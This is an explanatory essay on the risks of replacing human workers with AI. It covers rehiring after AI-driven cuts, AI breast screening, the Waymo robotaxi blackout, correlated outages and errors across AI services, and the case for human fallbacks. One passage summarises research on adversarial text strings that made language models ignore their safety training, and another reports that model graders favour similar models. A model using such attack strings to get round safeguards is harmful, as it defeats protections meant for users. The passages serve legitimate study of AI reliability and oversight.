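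The bank reversed the decision in August and admitted to Information Age that it had made an "error". It let the affected staff choose whether to stay, move to another post or leave, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. Only weeks had passed, so the bank could still restore an experienced team.

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, claimed that its customer-service chatbot was doing the work of 700 people. Boing Boing's *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings* reports that Klarna's chief executive later reversed a hiring freeze and told Bloomberg that customers needed humans. Klarna recruited remote workers on flexible terms for customers who wanted to speak to a person, but it also kept expanding the chatbot, which it said was doing the work of more than 800 agents by late 2025.

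Ford is a weaker example of a company rehiring workers it replaced with AI than many headlines suggest. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the 350 veterans Ford took on over three years included people from suppliers as well as former employees, and GoAuto adds that Ford promoted some from within. Motor1 says Ford rehired people it had let go in favour of AI, but neither of the other two accounts shows that the former employees had left because of AI.

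Ford admits that it expected too much of its automated quality checks and too little of experienced engineers. Many engineers left before Ford had preserved their knowledge, which limited how well its AI could detect problems early, according to Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*. By mid-2024 recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year. Ford still uses AI cameras in 33 plants, and veteran engineers now reprogram its AI tools and train younger staff. It has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, though it also made other changes.

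### How common rehiring is

In February 2026, Careerminds, which sells outplacement and redeployment services, polled 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that about a third of organisations with AI-led layoffs had since refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles, and a slightly larger share had refilled more than half. Just over half of the respondents said they rehired within six months, and a third said they had lost critical skills.

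The recruitment firm Robert Half found less rehiring than Careerminds did. According to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026), just under one in three American and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later filled the same or a similar one. Their most common reasons included needing more human oversight than they had expected. Both firms have a commercial interest in persuading employers to plan staffing more carefully, and the large gap between their results is a reason not to rely much on either number.

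The staff-assessment company SHL commissioned a third survey, an online poll of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain (SmarterArticles, *AI Rebounding*, 2026). SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 19.1% of the Americans said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them to return. That figure is very hard to believe, because across the whole US workforce it would mean about 30 million people, or 140 times as many as all the AI job cuts Challenger has counted since 2023. The headline of Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) instead treats the figure as a share of workers whom AI had replaced, a much smaller group.

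SHL's questions about going back may be more informative. Of those whose employers had asked them to return, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 8% would not return on any terms. The poll covered only people in work, so it missed retired staff, who are often the most experienced.

Employers that refill a role do not necessarily rehire the person who held it. Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, found that employers rehire 5.3% of the people whose jobs they end, a rate that has recently risen. The figure, quoted in Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*, covers departures for all reasons. If the rate is similar for AI layoffs, most of the refilled posts have gone to people who must first learn the work.

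Several widely repeated numbers about rehiring are forecasts. Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles. A company could count towards that half by refilling one post in a hundred. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Gartner has since predicted that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI, often at a much higher cost, according to Human Resources Director's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*.

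### Why a reliable system brings fewer second thoughts

Commonwealth Bank could see its mistake in the weekly call figures. Ford's problems took longer to appear, because most recalls happen after cars reach customers, but the costs eventually became obvious. In both cases, the AI performed badly enough that managers realized they still needed experienced people while those people were still available. If an AI system works well for ten years, managers get no such warning, and by then much of the former workforce will have gone.

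Suppose 20% of the former staff who could still come back become unavailable each year because they retire, move away or settle into other jobs. If the AI first fails badly after six months, 89% of the former staff are still available. If it first fails badly after five years, 33% are, and after ten years, 11%. The 20% rate is invented, and a booming job market or an ageing workforce would raise the actual rate.

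The reversals show that employers can correct a cut when AI performs poorly early on. That is reassuring about today's unreliable systems, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a reliable one failed. The more relevant group in the Careerminds survey is the 21.4% who said AI had fully replaced roles without any operational problems. These employers have no reason to rehire. They may well have made the right decision, but they will have the fewest people to call on if the AI fails later.

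Two papers from 2026 suggest why managers would not notice the loss, but neither has data on how often this happens. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, which describes itself as a conceptual synthesis, distinguishes "masking" from "erosion". Masking happens first, when managers see good output and assume that AI has replaced the ability behind it. Erosion follows as they hire fewer people, departing staff take their knowledge with them, and newcomers get fewer chances to learn.

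*AI Debris* warns that lost skills may not return by themselves, and gives two examples. The first is a tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants, then abandoned because it was biased against women. No public account shows whether Amazon's recruiters had become worse at judging applicants in the meantime, and the paper acknowledges that any such effect is an inference. The second, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, is much better documented, but the evidence concerns harm to families and the slow payment of compensation.

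Better evidence predates generative AI. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a company that stopped using software that kept accounts of its clients' fixed assets, such as machinery. Its accountants found they no longer fully understood the task and had to relearn it. Because the company still employed them, they could at least start at once.

### How long it takes to replace a workforce

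Whether an organisation can rebuild its fallback in time depends on how long it takes to train people and how long the service can go without them. The times below are rough, and recruitment can add several months for jobs that require medical or security checks.

| Job | Time to train a newcomer | How long the service can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | Weeks to a few months | Days or weeks, with long queues |
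| Emergency dispatcher | About six months to a year | Minutes |
| US air traffic controller | Two to three years, sometimes more | Minutes, unless airlines cancel flights |
| Radiologist | At least five years after qualifying as a doctor | Weeks, for routine screening |

The premise that organisations cannot replace lost capacity in time is therefore doubtful for much of customer service, where most of the known reversals happened. In the other three jobs, organisations could not train newcomers in time. They could still recruit people who are already trained, but other employers will have none to spare if they have made the same cuts.

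In August 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, most of the country's controller workforce. The FAA filled some of the gaps with supervisors and military controllers, and it restricted the number of flights. Airlines were soon flying most of their schedules again, but staffing took about a decade to recover. The air traffic system kept running because other people already knew the job and the government could reduce demand, which ambulance services have far less ability to do.

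A fall in the number of people starting careers may matter more in the long run than dismissals. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen such a decline. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* that firms adopting AI reduced their junior workforce mainly by hiring fewer people, which would not appear in a count of job cuts. Higher interest rates and the end of a boom in technology hiring may explain part of both results.

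When employers stop taking on trainees, the number of experienced staff doesn't fall until years later. Imagine a profession with 100 specialists, where three retire each year and training takes five years. Employers normally take on three trainees a year, but stop for five years because AI is doing so well. The number of specialists stays at 100 throughout the freeze, because trainees who started before it are still qualifying. If employers then resume training at the normal rate, nobody new qualifies for another five years and the profession shrinks to 85. It stays at 85 unless they train more than three people a year. Managers who waited for a shortage before resuming training would then have to wait at least five years for new specialists.

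### Breast screening with fewer human readers

The best example of AI replacing a human check and improving the results comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

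In the group screened without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI replaced the second radiologist for most women, but a radiologist still looked at every image and decided whether to call the woman back.

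| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the share of healthy women they correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are an important test because they include cancers that the readers missed and those that grew quickly afterwards. They were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It was large enough to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim.

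Screening detects some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not automatically save more lives. The trial also tested only one AI product, and the radiologists who used it had learned to read mammograms without it. Even so, a health service would have good reason to adopt the system and give its radiologists other work, especially if it had too few of them.

Suppose a screening service that sees 10,000 women a month has cut its reading staff to match the trial's AI workload, leaving enough to do about 11,500 readings a month. If the supplier then withdrew the software for a month, reading every mammogram twice would take about 20,700 readings, 80% more than the staff could manage.

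The service could keep double reading and let a queue form. By the end of the month, about 4,400 women would be waiting for a result. Once the AI returned, staff working 10% overtime would need four to five months to clear the queue. Alternatively, the service could have only one radiologist read each mammogram, which the remaining staff could just about manage within the month.

If we assume that one radiologist finds 10% fewer cancers than two do, the service would find about 45 cancers during the month without AI, compared with 50 under the old system. At the trial's rates, it would find about 64 in each month with AI. Over the year, it would detect roughly 150 more cancers than before, despite the outage. Judged by detection alone, the service would be right to give up its second readers.

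To get through that month safely, the service would need to decide in advance which women could wait and who could authorise single reading. It would also need viewing software that works when the AI is off, and perhaps an agreement to borrow readers from a region that uses a different supplier. The work remaining for humans would be too little to keep all its former readers in practice. England's screening programme expects each reader to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. By that standard, the hypothetical service has enough work for nearly 50 readers without AI but only about 27 with it.

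A permanent withdrawal would be much harder to handle. Radiologists take years to train, so to restore double reading with its existing staff, the service would have to invite women about every three and a half years instead of every two. The software could also fail without anyone noticing. If it gave misleadingly low scores for six months, more than 50,000 women would have had only one radiologist look at their mammograms. Rereading those mammograms would take the whole remaining staff more than four months, while another 10,000 women arrived for screening every month.

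## Whether AI systems fail together, and whether one can back up another

The screening service in that example would have much less trouble if it could switch to another company's software when its own supplier withdrew. The more often the two systems fail at the same time, the less human fallback such a switch could replace.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets.

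Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout. Sometimes, though, a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's filing with the state regulator, the car then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a queue formed.

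SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is almost certainly the number of stops rather than cars. Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet was about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and only 829 of them drove in the blacked-out area. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, or about two for each of those 829 cars.

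Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

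Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Waymo's fallback was a pool of people, and it had worked before. Waymo says its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and was effective in smaller outages. This fits the premise that organisations size their backup to the failures they have seen. The blackout knocked out traffic lights and also mobile networks, which the fallback needed. Stanford CIS observes that some robotaxis blocked others, so helpers might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard in a system that handles each car separately.

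Whether a driverless vehicle waits in the road for remote help is a design choice. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if nobody answers a request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with their remote helpers, but the company said the main problem in San Francisco was the queue of requests for help.

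### How better cars could make the queue longer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey the same month, Waymo wrote that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. It expected that to continue and said its staffing levels would "change accordingly".

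Nobody outside these companies can check whether 70 is enough. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. A hypothetical rate of requests for help can still show how the staffing problem works.

Suppose each car sends one request an hour and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer it. A fleet of 3,000 cars then keeps 25 of the company's 70 agents busy on average. If a blackout in one city makes 1,000 of the cars send 20 requests an hour each, the company needs about 183 agents to answer every request without a queue, 167 of them for the cars in the blackout. That is 2.6 times as many agents as it has.

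Next, suppose the software improves until normal requests fall tenfold, and the company cuts its staff from 70 to seven. The service is as well staffed as before on an ordinary day. But if a blackout still produces 20 requests an hour from each of the 1,000 cars, the company needs about 168 agents, 24 times as many as it has.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on duty | 70 | 7 |
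| Agents busy in a normal hour | 25 | 2.5 |
| Agents needed in the blackout | 183 | 168 |
| Shortage | 2.6 times | 24 times |
| Average wait in the blackout | About 6 minutes | About 90 minutes |
| Affected cars the staff could support without a queue | 320 | 32 |

The wait times account for stopped cars sending no further requests, and they assume that agents answer the other 2,000 cars first. A car that waits six minutes at a junction is a nuisance, but after 90 minutes it is effectively abandoned in the road.

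The result assumes that the improvement doesn't reduce requests during a blackout. If it also cut those requests tenfold, seven agents would face the same 2.6-fold shortage as 70 did before. This is similar to the earlier question of whether better-maintained power plants also resist the cold. Waymo has worked on the blackout problem by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shrink the spike in requests after another blackout, though it may not help in a flood or an earthquake.

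The last row of the table suggests that reducing demand for remote help could be cheaper than hiring more staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. A taxi service can do this because most passengers can travel by other means. But it has to act early, because a car that is already stuck may need help to move.

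### Shared infrastructure

A single event could stop many of Waymo's cars, which is unsurprising because they all belong to one company. Backup depends more on whether rival companies' AI systems fail together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services had trouble at the same time.

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | Cause given by the company |
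|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 | About 10:05 | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7:43 | 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google never acknowledged an incident, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

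The Claude and Grok outages may well have had a common cause. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent the full capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor SpaceX. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". But Anthropic did not name the infrastructure that failed, and it also uses computers from Amazon, Google and others. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), public information has not confirmed a shared cause.

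OpenAI's routing error looks separate. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports a theory from users on X that people who could not use Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI has not confirmed this. A similar shift of users may have occurred on 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down within hours of each other.

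On 3 September, outages at ChatGPT and Claude overlapped for at least 34 minutes, which would seldom happen by chance alone. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives uptime over 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude, or about eight and 13 hours of trouble. If the two failed independently, they would both be down for 0.36% × 0.6% of the time, or about three minutes in 90 days. The overlap is still weak evidence of a link, because coincidences happen and people examine the striking ones. Both services may also fail more often in American working hours, when demand is high, which would make overlaps more common even without shared equipment.

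Clearer cases of systems failing together come from further down the supply chain. In June 2025 a faulty update disabled many Google Cloud services, and several services of Cloudflare, a separate company, then failed because they relied on storage that used Google's cloud. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, concludes that buying from both companies had not given customers two independent systems. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat and Slack. Shelby adds that a firm cannot see how many others depend on the same supplier, so it may not know that a failure affecting it will also affect them.

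Disruptions at individual AI services have also become more frequent. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that days of severe disruption across four major AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted as severe if users filed more than ten times the usual number of complaints about an app.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two AI systems can run on separate equipment and still give the same wrong answer. Developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's output.

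In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared test answers from more than 350 models. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors. So did the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

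*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. As models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. It also reports that a model asked to grade others tends to give higher scores to those that resemble it. Both results weaken the case for relying on the best models to check each other.

Part of the trend may come from the tests themselves. A 2024 review of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, estimated that about 6% of its questions contain an error. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors. The studies also cover models that companies have since replaced, and multiple-choice questions cover only a narrow part of what AI now does.

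Shared errors could make a second model much less useful as a check on the first. Suppose a hospital runs two models, each 95% accurate, and sends a case to a doctor whenever they disagree. In 1,000 cases, the first model makes 50 mistakes. If the models err independently and pick among three wrong answers at random, they will agree on a wrong answer in about one case. Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. Both are then wrong in about 26 cases and agree in about 16 of those, so nearly a third of the first model's mistakes never reach a doctor. The second model is still useful because the other 34 do.

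Programs written separately by people can also fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write programs to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs is based on the same concern.

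Attackers can exploit weaknesses that models share. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that made those models ignore their safety training. The strings also worked on some commercial models, including GPT-3.5 in most attempts, but hardly ever on Claude 2. The overlap in weaknesses seems to vary a lot between pairs of models, so a buyer who wants one model to back up another would need to test that pair.

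### One flaw in every car

If the AI systems in a fleet are identical, a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. When one Waymo car misreads a lane closure, thousands of others may be liable to do the same, whereas one human driver's mistake tells us little about other drivers.

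A flaw in every car becomes a shared failure when something triggers it in all of them at once. Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The flaw stayed mostly hidden because few cars met a closed lane at any one time. It would have become a shared failure if all the cars had met closed lanes at once, as they met dark traffic lights during the blackout.

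Identical software also makes repairs quick. Waymo had fixed one of the two problems across its fleet by the time it filed the recall, but nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. However, faulty updates spread the same way. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at American emergency call centres. Suppliers can limit this risk by updating a few machines first and checking for problems before updating the rest.

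### Orders to stop

An AI system can also become unavailable because an authority orders its operator to stop. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. A similar restriction in May had also led to a nationwide pause, and Waymo did not begin to restore the rides until late July.

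A good safety record did not prevent the ban. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. But that record is weak evidence about freeway construction zones, because the company had carried passengers on freeways only since November 2025. The regulator therefore had reason to judge that danger separately from the average. For anyone planning a fallback, this means that even a system much safer than people overall can become unavailable by the next day.

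The ban did travellers little harm, because Waymo's cars still ran on ordinary streets and human drivers still used the freeways. Other orders have gone further. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Italians lost access for about four weeks. In October 2023 the California department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, one of Waymo's main rivals. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business the next year.

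A supplier can also withdraw. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX may take back the computing capacity it rents to Anthropic if it gives enough notice, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's reporting. Notice matters because an organisation with three months' warning can test a replacement, while one that learns of a ban on the day it takes effect can only use what it already has.

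### Failures that never trigger the fallback

In every case so far, somebody could see that the system had stopped. A silent failure gives no such signal, so people may never start the fallback. Engineers of large computer systems call a version of this problem grey failure, in which a component neither works properly nor fails outright. Shelby argues that AI makes grey failure the normal case. British financial rules, for example, measure a disruption mainly by how long it lasts, so a model that gives wrong answers on time may never breach them.

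*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse between early August and mid-September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model went to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic's tests did not catch the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users complained, but their reports were inconsistent because each fault affected different people at different times.

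Checking a small sample by hand is a slow way to find such a fault. Suppose a service makes 1,000 decisions a day, 2% of them wrong, and its staff review 20 a day. If the error rate doubles to 4%, they need to check about 390 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes nearly three weeks, during which the system makes about 390 extra mistakes.

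Silent failures also make a fallback less valuable. In the earlier example, an emergency service paid $6 million a year for a fallback that prevented $18 million of harm per failure. If half of all failures are silent and nobody notices them in time, the fallback prevents an average of only $9 million per failure. The break-even failure rate then doubles, from one failure every three years to two every three years. Such a service could do more good by spending money on detecting failures than on extra standby staff.

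### The best case for AI as its own fallback

Standby staff cost money every year, but a second AI supplier may charge almost nothing until it is used. Its model doesn't get worse through lack of practice, and an organisation can test it every night on that day's work. The model can also take over in minutes, while a service that has to rehire people may wait months.

Another option is a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Such models trail the best closed models by months, so a service that was satisfied with the leading model of a year ago can keep one about as good in its own building, where no supplier can switch it off or change it without warning.

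AI can also supply surge capacity. In the robotaxi example, 1,000 cars sent 20,000 requests an hour. No company would keep 183 people on duty for that, but it might rent enough computers for a second AI system to answer most of them. Human agents also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus displaying its stop sign, after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

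A second AI system can also help detect silent failure. Suppose the service with 1,000 decisions a day runs a second model on every case, and this model is also wrong 2% of the time. The two models normally disagree on about 4% of cases. If the first model's error rate doubles, disagreement rises to about 6%, and at that volume the service could detect the change within a day instead of three weeks. It would miss the change if both models had developed the same fault.

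These advantages depend on preparation. Tauschek advises organisations to keep the backup model's contract and access active, and to test the model on their own prompts, software tools and safety rules. A model that scores well on general tests may still format an answer in a way the dispatch software cannot read.

### What each kind of backup covers

No option covers all four ways of failing together.

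| Failure | Second supplier | Downloaded model on local computers | More copies of the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Yes, if it uses separate infrastructure and has room | Yes, if the local site has power | Only if the copies run elsewhere |
| Shared errors | Partly | Partly | No |
| One flaw across a fleet | Yes, if the flaw is the first supplier's own | Yes, if the flaw is the first supplier's own | No |
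| Withdrawal by order | Yes, if the order names one company | Yes for a supplier's decision, no for a ban on the use itself | No |

A second supplier may not have enough spare capacity to take on a failed supplier's customers. Suppose three suppliers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of all AI work, and each can handle a fifth more than its normal load. If the largest one fails, its customers' systems automatically send their work to the other two, which then receive all the work but can handle only 72% of it. They may handle even less, because software that gets no answer often tries again, which adds to the load. A customer can pay a supplier to reserve capacity, but it then has to pay every year to keep that backup ready, much as it did with people.

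A local model avoids that queue and keeps running when the internet connection fails. Its owner has to buy enough computers for the busiest night and maintain them, and those computers can share faults with the others in the building. If a bad security update disables every machine in a dispatch room, the model stops working along with the call-taking software.

Shared errors are the hardest to guard against, because both kinds of backup are AI models trained in broadly similar ways. Different models catch many of each other's mistakes, but they miss those on which they agree, and nothing in the output marks these as wrong.

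A regulator's order against one company leaves its rivals' systems available. But regulators may also ban an entire use of AI, such as judging how urgent an emergency call is. That makes every model unavailable for the job at once, including a downloaded one that still works. Only people or older software without AI could then do the job.

Switching suppliers is hardly possible for machines in the physical world. Another company's software cannot simply take over a Waymo car, because that software was built and tested for different sensors. On the night of the blackout, the practical alternative was a human driver. One resident told Fortune that he took an Uber to the airport, whose driver had to swerve through five Waymo cars outside his home.

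A good AI backup also weakens the case for keeping a human fallback. Suppose the emergency service adds a second AI system for $0.5 million a year, and it works as well as the human fallback in 80% of failures. It prevents an average of $14.4 million of harm per failure, so it is worth having even if the main system fails only once in 28 years. The $6 million human fallback now helps only in the other 20% of failures, when both AI systems are down. It is worth keeping only if such failures happen more often than once every three years. If they also hit neighbouring services, raising the harm to $80 million, the threshold is once every 12 years.

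A service that dismissed its people on these grounds might well be right. But by the rule of three, it would need 36 years without a joint failure to rule out a rate of one every 12 years. ChatGPT and Claude have both been on the market only since 2023, and they have already been down at the same time at least twice. An emergency service with separate data centres and reserved capacity should do better, but no pair of AI systems has run long enough for anyone to know how much better.

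## Keeping the ability to run without AI

Until two AI systems have gone a long time without failing together, an institution that provides an essential service needs some way to work without either. Optimists expect institutions to keep such a fallback because regulators will insist on it or people will remember the last failure. Two large outages in November 2026 tested some older methods. Nobody has attributed either outage to AI, but both stopped systems that millions of people relied on.

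### Two outages in November 2026

On 12 November, Microsoft announced that it was investigating a problem with its online mailboxes. Email was down for almost 24 hours, but no messages were lost, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Roda explains in *When nobody checks the work* that an earlier upgrade had introduced a fault, which a later network change exposed.

The next afternoon the FAA stopped every departure in the United States. A contractor was replacing copper wire with fibre at a remote site when a router began flooding other routers with traffic. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that radio was unstable at up to 17 of the 22 regional control centres and that the halt lasted more than four hours. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it lasted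 about five hours.

| Service | What failed | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| City of Baltimore | Email, with delays | City services |
| Unity Health Toronto | Some email | Patient care |
| UK Supreme Court | Incoming email | Online portal and contact forms |
| US air travel | All departures, for four to five hours | Landing of aircraft already in the air |

The first three rows come from notices collected in ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). The institutions wrote these notices during the outage and had some interest in sounding calm. Associated Press' *Microsoft Outage Shows Risks of Relying on a Single Tech Provider* (2026) reports that other institutions had more trouble, including schools that lost their usual means of communication.

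Most organisations could manage without email for a day because many messages could wait and other channels still worked. *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some businesses kept in touch with customers by telephone during the Microsoft outage. People use the telephone every day, so nobody had to maintain it as a special backup. An AI assistant might have been a less dependable substitute. Anthropic said the outage had also affected some services involving its chatbot, Claude.

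*Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* (Hurt, 2026) reports that controllers brought about 3,500 planes down safely while their radio and radar came and went. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, credited "well-known procedures". *NATCA president outlines cause of disastrous airline ground stop* (Gruenberg, 2026) quotes Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, telling the BBC that "there's no playbook for this". Both may be right, since controllers have procedures for losing contact with an aircraft, but Daniels was describing a fault that kept spreading and that nobody could yet diagnose.

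The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as its main ones, Roda reports, so one fault could affect both. The agency coped mainly by reducing the number of flights it had to handle. Airways Magazine's *Explained* reports that the FAA had not lost all its radar or communications and stopped departures as a precaution. Stopping departures was a good fallback because an aircraft on the ground is safe. Airlines cancelled about 750 flights at Atlanta that day, and schedules there were nearly normal by Monday.

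These outages are limited evidence about AI because people were still doing the central work. The controllers who landed the planes had been directing traffic all day. If software had been spacing aircraft for ten years, the same outage would have left 3,500 planes to controllers who rarely did that work themselves. The FAA had expanded an AI planning system nationwide three days before the outage, but officials did not link it to the fault.

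AI may nevertheless make ordinary outages more common for a while. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report no sign that the outages they cover, all from one week, were linked or hostile. But they note that AI tools are finding many security flaws, and that rushing to repair them can itself cause faults. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls waiting for other firms to try a software patch first, which he thinks is now too risky. He also says boards underfund stability because the presentations they see don't show the outages they avoided.

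### Rules that assume the service will fail

Regulators can require spending that a board would otherwise cut. British financial regulators, for example, require firms to plan as if a disruption has already happened. Each firm must identify its important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the firm could allow before the harm became intolerable. It must then work out which people, systems and suppliers each service needs, and test whether it could stay within the limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms have had to meet these requirements in full since March 2025.

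The rules apply regardless of how often a system fails. A bank whose payment system fails once a century has the same duty to recover within its tolerance as one whose system fails every year. Firms therefore can't cut backup just because failures have become rarer, and they will sometimes pay for backup that they would drop under the break-even rule.

Reliability can still weaken the rules, because a firm's managers judge which scenarios are "plausible" enough to test. After ten years without disruption, they may doubt they could lose their AI supplier for a month, and so leave that scenario out. Firms also set their own tolerances, although supervisors can challenge them.

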